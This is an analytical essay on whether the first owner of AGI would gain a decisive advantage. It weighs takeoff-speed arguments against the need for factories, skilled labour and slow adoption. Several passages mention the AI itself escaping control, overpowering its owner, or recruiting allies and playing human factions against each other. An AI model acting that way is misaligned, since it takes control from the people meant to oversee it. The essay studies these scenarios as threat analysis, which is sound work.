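# Would AGI be a decisive advantage? The role of science, industry and skilled labour

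## What is in dispute: AGI, decisive advantage and complementary capacity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Several companies are trying to build it, and the American and Chinese governments both treat AI as a matter of national power. People who expect these companies to succeed disagree about whether the first owner would gain something close to control of the world or only a head start, whose value would be limited by the owner's factories, power stations, laboratories and engineers.

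### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI vary in how much they require. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts with a loose one, human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND, an American research organisation, requires systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted most of that study, and human researchers directed and checked it. Economists often use a stricter definition. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), also from RAND, cites several who take AGI to mean machines that can do every task a human can.

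The choice of definition matters because of physical work. If AGI can by definition do every human task, including welding and nursing, then a country that has it can never run short of skilled labour, and the definition has already settled much of the dispute. If AGI covers only cognitive work, it can write the maintenance schedule for a chip factory but needs a robot or a technician to change the filter. The narrower definition is preferable because it leaves open whether a country with AGI could still run short of skilled labour.

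A machine's ability to do a job is also different from its use in the economy. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of such questions can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, which hardly explains a 69-year gap. The survey dates from 2023 and forecasts have moved earlier since, but the researchers plainly expected full automation to come long after machines were capable of it.

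*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. Some of the boldest claims about AGI are actually about superintelligence, so they also assume that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence.

During 2026 the leading AI developers moved beyond chatbots to agents, programs that take a goal, break it into steps and carry them out by operating other software. Shivam, in *AI in 2026*, gives the example of an agent that examines a codebase, finds an error, writes a fix and runs the tests. In September OpenAI said that its model GPT-6 Astra marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). It launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's own safety assessment rates the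 new model High for AI self-improvement and Critical, the level above High, for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Robots have also made some progress, though on a narrow task. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that robots running a Google DeepMind model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, succeeded 96% of the time at sorting parts in working Mercedes-Benz factories. A model with high ratings is not necessarily a good all-round worker. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness, and mostly kept using an older rival. None of these results shows a system that does nearly all the cognitive work people do.

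### Large, lasting and decisive advantages

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage*. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as technological and other advantages that enable their holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma).

A decisive strategic advantage is a very high bar. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that it also depends on how far its holder is ahead of rivals, so a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may take much more than the power to destroy. Two states with large nuclear arsenals can ruin each other, for example, without either dominating. The dominant party may also have to be safe from every attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

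People often use "decisive advantage" to mean something weaker, either that a lead in AGI would be large or that it would last.

The size of an advantage is measured at a single moment. A firm whose AI does the work of a million extra engineers has a large advantage, even if a competitor has the same AI eighteen months later. A lasting advantage can be small. A country can stay a tenth richer than its neighbour for a century, for example, without being able to dictate anything to it. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on what the other side can still do about it, such as refuse, fight back or catch up. A short lead could in principle be decisive if the leader used it to disarm the follower or shut it out of the technology for good. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but this large advantage did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

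One can object that Washington might have got more out of its monopoly had it been willing to. Sytsma treats dominance as a capacity that an economy gives its owner, and the political intent to use it as a separate question. Sytsma also distinguishes a first-mover advantage, a temporary initial lead, from a "decisive economic advantage", a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

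These distinctions affect what counts as evidence. A company's scores on this month's benchmarks are evidence of the size of its lead, but weak evidence of anything else. Fast copying by rivals is strong evidence against a lasting lead, but much weaker evidence against the risk that somebody might use a six-month lead to do something irreversible.

### Complementary capacity

CNAS argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state with AGI would still have to apply it to worthwhile tasks at lower cost than the alternatives, and in some cases it might not be able to turn AGI into dominance at all.

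*Complementary capacity* is what AGI must be combined with to produce power or wealth: laboratories, factories, energy, chips, trained workers, and organisations that can change how they operate. Suppose an AI designs a better battery in an afternoon. It can help with every later step, but someone still has to make the cells, charge and discharge them for months to see how they age, find a supplier for the electrolyte, and build a factory.

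Some of this capacity goes into running the AI itself. Sytsma models two competing economic blocs and tracks separately how good each bloc's AI is, how widely its economy uses that AI, and how much hardware it has to run it. In some versions of the model, a shortage of chips, data centres or electricity caps the use of AI, however strong the incentive to use more.

How much complementary capacity matters also depends on what the owner of AGI is trying to do. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control over the AI, and knock-on effects in politics. The first depends heavily on factories. Influence over information needs data centres and an audience, but little heavy industry. Military capabilities may or may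 not need factories, since drones have to be manufactured but cyberattacks are software.

### A worked example

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input to production can replace another. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other and firms cut the ratio in which they use it by 2%, the elasticity is 2. If they cut the ratio by only 0.5%, it is 0.5. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits output.

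Economists have a standard formula for this, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Take two inputs with equal weights, cognitive work *C* and physical input *P* (machines, materials, energy, hands). Output *Y* is then

Y = (½ · C^ρ + ½ · P^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ is the elasticity. At σ = 1 the exponent ρ is zero and the formula has no value as written, but its limit is simple: Y = √(C · P).

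The example starts with one unit of each input, which produces one unit of output. AGI then multiplies cognitive work by 100 while physical input stays the same.

- With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula averages the reciprocals of the inputs. Half of 1/100 plus half of 1 is 0.505, and output is 1/0.505, or about 2.
- With an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of 100, which is 10.
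- With an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½, and the formula averages the square roots. Half of 10 plus half of 1 is 5.5, and output is 5.5 squared, or about 30.

The table carries the same arithmetic two steps further.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a 100-fold rise in cognitive work | Output after a 10,000-fold rise | Extra output from doubling physical input after the 100-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
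| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 41% |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | 8% |

In the top row, output cannot exceed 2, however much thinking is available or how good it is, unless physical input increases. Output then rises almost in proportion to that input. In the bottom row, a second set of factories adds little output.

A follower with no AGI, but with an economy three times as large in both inputs, would produce 3. If the elasticity is 0.5, this follower still outproduces the leader, 3 to 2, but if the elasticity is 2, the leader produces ten times as much as the follower.

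This example is illustrative, not an estimate. The 100-fold rise and the equal weights are arbitrary, and no real economy has a single elasticity of substitution for software, shipbuilding and surgery. Substitution also tends to get easier over time, as people redesign their work around inputs that have become cheap. The example also holds physical input fixed, and whether it would stay fixed is one of the points in dispute.

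The elasticity in this example measures how easily thinking can substitute for physical things. Many economic models of AGI use a different elasticity, which measures how easily machines can substitute for workers. Sytsma, for instance, assumes that AGI is a perfect substitute for human labour (an appendix relaxes this assumption, and a decisive economic advantage remains possible). Someone can consistently believe that AGI would replace every office worker and that it would still have to wait for electrical transformers.

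### Three positions and what divides them

The first position is that whoever builds AGI first, whatever the state of their industry, could gain a lead that no rival could undo. The second is that AGI, like earlier technologies, gives large advantages only to those who have the complementary capacity to use it. The third is that industry matters, but AGI would build it quickly, with machines that make more machines.

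In terms of the example, people who think AGI would be decisive by itself believe either that the elasticity is high or that the outputs that settle a contest need little physical input. Those who stress adoption and industry think the elasticity is low and physical input grows slowly. Those who expect AGI to build its own industry can accept that the elasticity is low, because they don't expect physical input to stay scarce for long.

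Whether AGI would be a decisive advantage depends heavily on how much research needs experiments. Theoretical work in mathematics needs computers but no laboratory. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that around the end of November 2026 Anthropic said its models had identified a new theoretical method of attacking mathematical problems on which encryption relies, and that nobody could yet use it for practical attacks. On 2 December American security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and the experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. A new drug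 or alloy needs physical testing unless simulation can replace most of it, and people disagree about how far it can.

They also disagree about how fast anyone could build industry, even with unlimited expert advice. A large factory takes years to build today. If AGI and robots cut that to months, a leader in AGI that starts with little industry may soon build enough. If they cut it by only a fifth, existing industrial powers keep most of their advantage.

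Whether AGI would be a decisive advantage depends partly on how long the lead lasts, since rivals can copy it, steal it or develop it independently. If the follower is a year behind and the leader's new factories take four years to build, both sides will have AGI long before those factories produce anything, and the outcome will depend on each side's ability to build. With a five-year lead, the factories would be producing before the follower had AGI. The same could happen if a shorter lead grew because the leader's AI was speeding up its own development.

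Finally, a state that could disable its rival's nuclear forces or power grid would not need the larger economy, and an elasticity of 0.5 in manufacturing would not protect the rival. Cyberattacks are the obvious way to do this, because software doesn't need factories and defences take time to replace. For example, Arab News reports that officials in the United States, Britain and elsewhere aim to move to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031.

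## The case that a lead in AGI is decisive by itself

People who think the first owner of AGI could dominate everyone else usually argue in five steps. AGI takes over AI research. Its capability then rises quickly. A lead of a few months becomes a gap that would normally take years to open. The leader turns that gap into weapons, cyber power, better strategy and wealth. It then uses these to stop its rivals from catching up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. The argument also depends on the assumption that the leader can control its own AI. Someone who accepts the five steps but rejects that assumption will expect the AI rather than its owner to end up dominant.

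### How a few months could become a large gap

Human researchers limit the speed of AI progress because their number is limited and they take years to train. Amadori and colleagues explain that once AI systems could do most or all of the research, progress would depend on how good those systems were. Chips or electricity might still run short, but the AI might ease these shortages too, for example by designing faster chips and speeding up their production.

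In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the speed of improvement depends on how much effort goes into improving a system and on how hard the system is to improve, which he calls recalcitrance. At first, human researchers in many organisations supply most of the effort. After what he calls the crossover point, the system itself supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. He also gives reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. A machine that understood text as well as a ten-year-old, but read at machine speed, could absorb a huge library within weeks. Its owner could also buy more computers and run more copies. This last point is weaker now. Bostrom imagined a program that ran on a personal computer, which its owner could scale up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. He added that a program that already needed a supercomputer would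 cost far more to expand, and today's leading models are of that kind.

Bostrom illustrates how a modest lead could become decisive with two projects six months apart. Each needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover point, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader gets there in month 12, while the follower reaches the crossover point only in month 15. The lead is still six months, but for three months the leader has a strongly superintelligent system while humans are still doing most of the work to improve the follower's.

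Leads of this length are common. For six military and space technologies of the Cold War, Bostrom estimates that the second superpower trailed the first by anywhere from about one month (human spaceflight) to 60 months (missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads). If the transition to superintelligence took days or weeks, a rival even a month behind would not have started it when the leader finished, but if it took decades, several projects would probably be going through it at the same time.

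Followers can normally catch up by imitation, which is easier than invention. Bostrom compares them to cyclists sheltering behind the rider in front, who lose that shelter if they drop too far back. A follower far enough behind might be unable to use the leader's discoveries even if it heard about them. An AI project might also leak less than a human one, because the AI's parts have no grievances and can't be hired away by a competitor.

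In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AGI around 2027 and vastly superhuman AI about a year later, according to an unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*. On this schedule, a rival one year behind would still be at AGI when the leader had vastly superhuman AI.

### What the leader would do with the gap

Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, working day and night on military technology. His example of what a technological lead can do in war is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner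 estimates that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. It had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights, none of which he considers godlike. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage.

His other analogy squeezes twentieth-century military history into less than ten years. An army would go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, then to supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles, then to stealth and precision weapons. A rival two years behind would be fighting with equipment from a different era.

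The Gulf War shows that a generation's lead in equipment can outweigh numbers. However, the coalition's weapons had already been built, and its soldiers had trained with them for years. Designs alone would not have given it that advantage. The victory also fell far short of domination, since Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. Production is a problem for the compressed century too, because each new generation of weapons would need new production lines, which would also have to be built within a couple of years.

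Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect superintelligence to speed up all later military innovation. They describe two kinds of advantage a state could gain. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overturn nuclear deterrence as well, perhaps by tracking every submarine or intercepting every missile. They compare the only state with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

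Readers argued over this analogy years earlier, in the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion guide to Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage. One pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards twice defeated empires of millions. Others replied that epidemics were much of the reason, and that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought this missed the point, since an AI could also recruit allies and set human factions against each other. That seems right about allies, which a newcomer can find without owning any factories, but the epidemics were luck that a planner couldn't count on.

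The last step is to make the lead permanent. Amadori and colleagues reason that once AI improves itself, any gap will grow faster and faster, so even a small early lead could become insurmountable. They find similar reasoning among AI developers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Anthropic, which had an interest in persuading investors, claimed in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. The leader could then use threats or force to shut down every other AI programme. Aschenbrenner prefers a deal in which the United States, once it was clearly winning, would persuade its adversaries to accept rules against proliferation, as it did with nuclear weapons.

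The leader's relative lead grows only if being ahead makes it improve at a faster rate than its rival. If both sides improve by the same percentage each month, a leader that is twice as capable stays twice as capable.

Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that the advantage could be enormous but do not recommend racing for it. They expect rivals to see the danger and sabotage any project that comes close, with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. The leader might therefore never reach the fifth step.

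### Which steps need laboratories and factories

Some of these claims are about work that would not require laboratories or factories. AI research is the clearest example, although it needs huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. Other examples are hacking, deception and strategic advice. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, sorts the routes to domination partly by the materials they need: nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons need a laboratory, but cyberweapons need only a computer.

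Other claims assume that the leader can get the factories in time. Aschenbrenner writes of billions of drones, millions of missile interceptors and growth rates in the tens of percent a year. He expects AI to solve robotics and robot factories to multiply quickly, so this part of his argument is a version of the third position, that AGI would build its own industry.

His argument relies less on factories when the lead is shorter. With a lead of years, he expects both better technology and superior production. But he also says that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", which suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be enough before they were widely deployed, through hacking that shuts down the enemy's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, or biological weapons designed in simulation. Only the hacking needs neither a factory nor a laboratory, so the claim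 that AGI would be decisive without new industry depends mostly on cyberattacks and on influencing people.

Industry also matters before the first step. Aschenbrenner argues that China can compete partly because it is so good at building. He expects industrial mobilisation, above all electricity supply, to limit the largest training clusters more than chips do, and notes that in a decade China added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect a state's power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. Neither work supports the idea that a state could dominate the world with clever software alone.

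### Could gradual progress have the same result?

All of this seems less plausible if AI improves gradually and in many places at once. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this objection in a guest contribution to Grace's guide. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everybody else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. One reader answered that the team would only have to outproduce, for example, the world's armies. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

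In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts Christiano's picture of the future, "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but argues that one project might still dominate. He claims that at any time since the Industrial Revolution, a great power 30 years ahead of the rest could have conquered the world. Ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years, and Germany's 1939 forces would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months would give the same advantage. Technology projects often have leads of that length.

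No country got 30 years ahead in the industrial era. Britain tried to keep its machines secret, but it couldn't stop knowledge from leaking out of an entire economy. Kokotajlo thought a single AI project could keep its discoveries secret for a few years, because spies would not become 10 to 100 times better and investors would not become 10 to 100 times less patient. The leader would use everyone's public discoveries plus its own private ones, so it could pull ahead of each rival without making more discoveries than all of them combined. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over.

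He later withdrew the argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, from around January 2021, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 30 secret ideas and its rival discovers ten a year, the project is three years ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold and the rival finds 100 a year, the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would now need 300 secret ideas.

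Kokotajlo compares competing projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the distance between the cars grows but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in time shrinks dramatically. He concludes that widely distributed progress creates a strong automatic force against any one project gaining a decisive advantage.

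The correction shows that faster progress alone won't produce a decisive advantage, because much of the acceleration has to happen inside the leading project. Bostrom's example assumes this, since each system improves mainly through its own efforts after the crossover point. But the correction doesn't show that gradual progress is safe. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano also agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war easily, though not that a company could.

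### Is it the level or the gap that counts?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a lead of a single level in AI capability would be decisive. Supporters of a race seem to believe that there is some level N at which an AI is decisive against any weaker one, including one at level N−1. But very advanced AI might well defeat today's AI and still not defeat a system slightly behind it, and a state might need to be at level 30 while its rivals were at 15. Reaching AGI first would then do little to secure a decisive advantage if a rival reached it soon afterwards.

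Arguments about the race to AGI often assume that whoever comes second gets roughly nothing, and the objection undermines this premise. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the same assumption in a model of two players who must decide when to deploy AGI. A catastrophe would hit both players whichever of them caused it, so the expected harm is the same whether a player deploys or waits. Only the prize then affects the timing, and the players deploy even when they expect a loss. Tan also finds that this result disappears if the second player gets a large enough share of the prize. If a close second is still in a strong position, the pressure to race is weaker than the model implies.

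The best argument that a lead in AGI is decisive depends on the size of the gap. In the Gulf War, the coalition was decades ahead of Iraq, rather than one model of tank ahead. AGI matters because it may be the level at which gaps start to grow quickly. Suppose each level of AI capability takes a year to reach until level 10, when AI automates AI research, and each later level takes a month. A follower one year behind is at level 9 when the leader reaches level 10. By the time the follower reaches level 10, the leader is at level 22. The follower is still one year behind, but the gap has grown from one level to twelve. If later levels get harder and take longer, the gap narrows again.

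Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum anticipate this reply and answer that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage. This is a good reason for a state not to race, but a weaker reason to doubt that the lead would be decisive, because the leading AI might still overpower everyone, including its owner.

Their points about theft and sabotage are more damaging. They rate AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while stopping the most determined state hackers takes level 5. In the example, a follower that stole the leader's model in month 11 would make up eleven levels in a day, provided it had the chips and the skill to use it. Aschenbrenner agrees this could happen. He expected China to steal the key algorithms unless American companies tightened their security, and warned that it could start its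 own intelligence explosion with a stolen copy of an automated researcher.

A narrow lead could still be decisive by itself if the leader acted before the follower could steal or copy anything. The leader would need an attack that worked at level N, that a defender at level N−1 could not stop, and that disabled the rival's AI. But the defender would have an AI almost as good as the attacker's to find and repair its weaknesses, and nothing in the argument so far shows that such an attack is possible at any level.

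## The case that advantage goes to those who adopt and build

If a narrow lead in AGI is not enough to defeat rivals outright, the leader has to gain power more slowly, by using AGI throughout its economy and armed forces. A rival that does this better could end up more powerful, even if it got AGI second.

### Ding's thesis

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this argument about earlier technologies and applies it to AI. A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity, is one that most sectors can use and that improves as it spreads. Ding adds in *Research*, an annotated list of his publications, that such a technology works in combination with other inventions, which people have to make separately. Electric cars don't meet this definition. Ding explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that AI is changing the electric car industry, for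 instance by predicting when parts need maintenance, but electric cars are not changing AI.

His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that a technological revolution shifts economic power towards the state that spreads the new technology through its whole economy, even if another state invented it. He bases this on three past industrial revolutions. He opposes the theory that states rise by monopolising innovation in a few fast-growing industries, or "leading sectors".

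A technology that spreads widely can add more to an economy than one that transforms a single industry. Suppose an industry that makes up 2% of the economy doubles its productivity. The economy gains about 2%. If a general-purpose technology raises productivity by only 5%, but does so in four-fifths of the economy, the gain is 4%. A country can have that gain even if it bought the technology abroad.

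Ding argues that some countries spread technology faster because they train more ordinary engineers. A few brilliant people may be enough for a breakthrough, but thousands of firms then need somebody competent to fit it to their own machines, records and customers. Education systems and technical associations supply these people. They also keep the companies that make the technology and those that use it informed of each other's needs. For AI, Ding recommends community colleges and skill certificates (Wang, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*).

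The thesis depends on followers having access to the technology. Ding thinks they will, because it is difficult for one country to corner all the innovations in a foundational technology. But if the first owner of AGI could keep it secret and refuse to sell access, a rival's engineers would have no AGI to put to use.

### Why adoption takes years

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known version of the argument that AI will spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject treating AI as a separate species. Their word "normal" is slightly misleading, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan tells Mounk that he expects a transformation perhaps as large as the industrial revolutions, but over decades.

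Narayanan's slides, titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages, from invention to adaptation. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is an innovation, meaning a product people can use. Early adoption comes next, when individuals start making simple apps with the editor, followed by adaptation, when people change what they do because the technology exists. Benchmarks measure the first stage and don't help much in predicting whether the later ones will go well.

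Suppose an insurance company wants to use AI to settle claims. The AI reads a claim in seconds, but the claim still waits three days for a manager's signature because the company designed its procedures for human clerks. To gain more, the company has to redesign the work, decide who is responsible for a wrongly refused claim, satisfy its regulator and retrain its staff, and it will get some of this wrong the first time.

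Safety requirements can delay the use of a technology until it is no longer new. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in China, writes that the American military's accreditation for national security work can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a 20-month-old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a government that believed it was in a decisive race could shorten the process and accept more accidents.

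A few slow steps can hold up everything else. If a job consists of ten equally long steps and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the job gets ten times faster and no more, however good the AI becomes. The Stanford economist Charles Jones builds a growth model on this idea, in which tasks that still need people are "weak links". According to Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, weak links slow the effect of AI without cancelling it. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and he thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automated nearly all of them. (Anthropic approached Jones about a job after he had finished the article, and he has worked there since June 2026.)

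Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). A nuclear test is unmistakable, and the bomb changed world politics at once, but they expect AGI to be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects. In their view, no capability threshold would have special significance, and a company that announced it had crossed one would still need many complementary innovations before its system changed much. They have kept to this view as the models improved. Their *At a glance* lists essays from 2026 which argue that AI won't replace software engineers and won't automatically make legal services cheaper.

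Programming is an awkward case for them, though. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, a change that took only a few years. This fits the general theory, because these researchers understand the tool, work entirely on computers and need nobody's permission to use it. But "decades" is a poor forecast for work of this kind, which includes AI research itself. Even the critique *ai is not normal technology* accepts that adoption is slow where safety is critical. The dispute is over how much of the work that matters in a contest between states will adopt AI as slowly as hospitals do, rather than as quickly as software companies.

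### The productivity J-curve

Adoption is also expensive, and much of the expense does not appear in economic statistics as investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson examine the consequences in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Statisticians record a firm's purchase of a computer as investment, but if employees then spend a year reorganising the firm around the computer, the statistics include their wages and mostly omit the value of the better way of working they create.

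Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces one unit a year. It adopts AI, and ten of them stop production for three years to rewrite procedures, clean up data and train their colleagues. For simplicity, assume the AI brings no benefit until they finish, and the know-how they create each year is worth the ten units they would have made. In the fourth year the ten return to production, and the firm's output per worker is 15% higher than at the start.

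| Year | Workers making the product | Workers reorganising the firm | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 3 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 onwards | 100 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, stays low, then jumps by 28%. This dip and rise give the curve its name. True productivity is flat for three years and then rises by 15%, so the statistics understate growth at first and overstate it later. The firm gives up a total of 30 units and recovers them by the end of year 5.

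The error falls mainly on total factor productivity. RAND, in a paper on AI and productivity, describes this as the growth in output per hour that remains after accounting for better-qualified workers and more capital per worker. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that correcting for intangible investment related to computer hardware and software raised the level of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

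Now imagine two countries full of such firms. Country A gets the AI in year 0, but its firms don't start to reorganise until year 3. Country B gets the AI in year 1, and its firms start at once. In year 2, A looks more productive, 1.00 to 0.90. In years 4 and 5, B is ahead, 1.15 to 0.90. From year 6 they are level again. So better adoption also gives only a temporary lead, unless the gains build on each other or A's firms never find the people they need.

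The J-curve shows that weak productivity figures soon after a breakthrough are compatible with large gains later. It is easy to misuse because such figures fit failure equally well, since a firm that wastes three years on a useless reorganisation has the same dip.

### Converting AGI into power

In the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes applies this reasoning to states and argues that each of the five mechanisms by which AGI could shift the balance of power has limits. The work of Jones, Ding and Graylin helps show where some of those limits are.

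Growth, the first mechanism, runs into Jones's weak links, because it depends on the steps that the state hasn't automated.

Influence over the world's information depends on other countries choosing to use the leader's systems, and it may bring less control than it appears to. Graylin notes that Chinese developers can't track in detail how people use their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer also can't cut off a government that already has a copy. A company that rents out access to a model on its own servers has more leverage, but that leverage gives customers a reason to look for another supplier.

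Ding and Allan Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2023) studies how electricity changed warfare. It concludes that general-purpose technologies affect armed forces broadly but after a delay, partly by raising productivity in the wider economy, and favour forces that can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology. Aschenbrenner takes nearly the opposite view, expecting a short lead in superintelligence to be worth decades of weapons development. The electricity case doesn't settle the question for AI, because electricity had no equivalent of a cyberattack, which can be launched across a border the day it is written.

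The fourth mechanism, large-scale loss of control, could leave the first builder worse off than before. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), Stokes argues that a system out of control could harm both the United States and China, so they share an interest in preventing that. The last mechanism, political effects, can also weaken the state that has AGI. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society so that the United States and other countries stay cohesive. A government facing mass unemployment and unrest at home would find it harder to use its new capabilities abroad.

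Stokes still treats a lead in AGI as important. He recommends that Washington prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which would make little sense if the first owner didn't gain much. He also finds that China isn't pursuing AGI as a formally defined national goal. Its latest five-year plan refers only to exploring paths towards AGI, while the country invests heavily in robotics and other AI that acts in the physical world. If the hard part is turning AGI into an advantage, this approach may be a sensible way to prepare.

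### Graylin's argument that there is no finish line

Graylin goes further than Stokes and thinks a decisive advantage may be a mirage. He argues that the AI race has no finish line, because AI improves continuously and in many dimensions. He also disputes that the United States can hold its lead by denying China chips. By his account, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three while export controls tightened. Nor does he accept that the winner will take everything, because models are becoming commodities that buyers can get from many suppliers at low prices.

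He supports this last claim with evidence from 2025 and early 2026. The most popular model among users of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, changed nearly every month in 2025. Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year scored within a few percent of the leading American ones and cost about a tenth as much. Small models that run on an iPhone performed about as well as the best models of a year earlier. He argues that when models are this cheap and plentiful, the advantage goes to whoever uses them best across an economy.

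Graylin describes the contest as partly an "innovation race", with many rounds and many winners, and partly a "platform race", which depends on how many developers and users adopt a system. He thinks Washington is preparing for an arms race instead. Platform races don't always stay open to newcomers, though. Two companies' operating systems run almost all the world's smartphones, and latecomers with good products have failed to displace them. If AI platforms work the same way, adoption could make an early lead last.

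His evidence is good against the claim that today's leaders can no longer be caught. It is weaker against the argument that gaps will start to grow once AI automates AI research, because that argument allows rivals to stay close until then. Also, not every model is a commodity that anyone can buy. Binder reports that the American government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release, when the hacking abilities of such models were causing alarm. Governments are likely to do this more often as the best models become more dangerous. Controls may fail, though, and Graylin points to reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos, another restricted Anthropic model.

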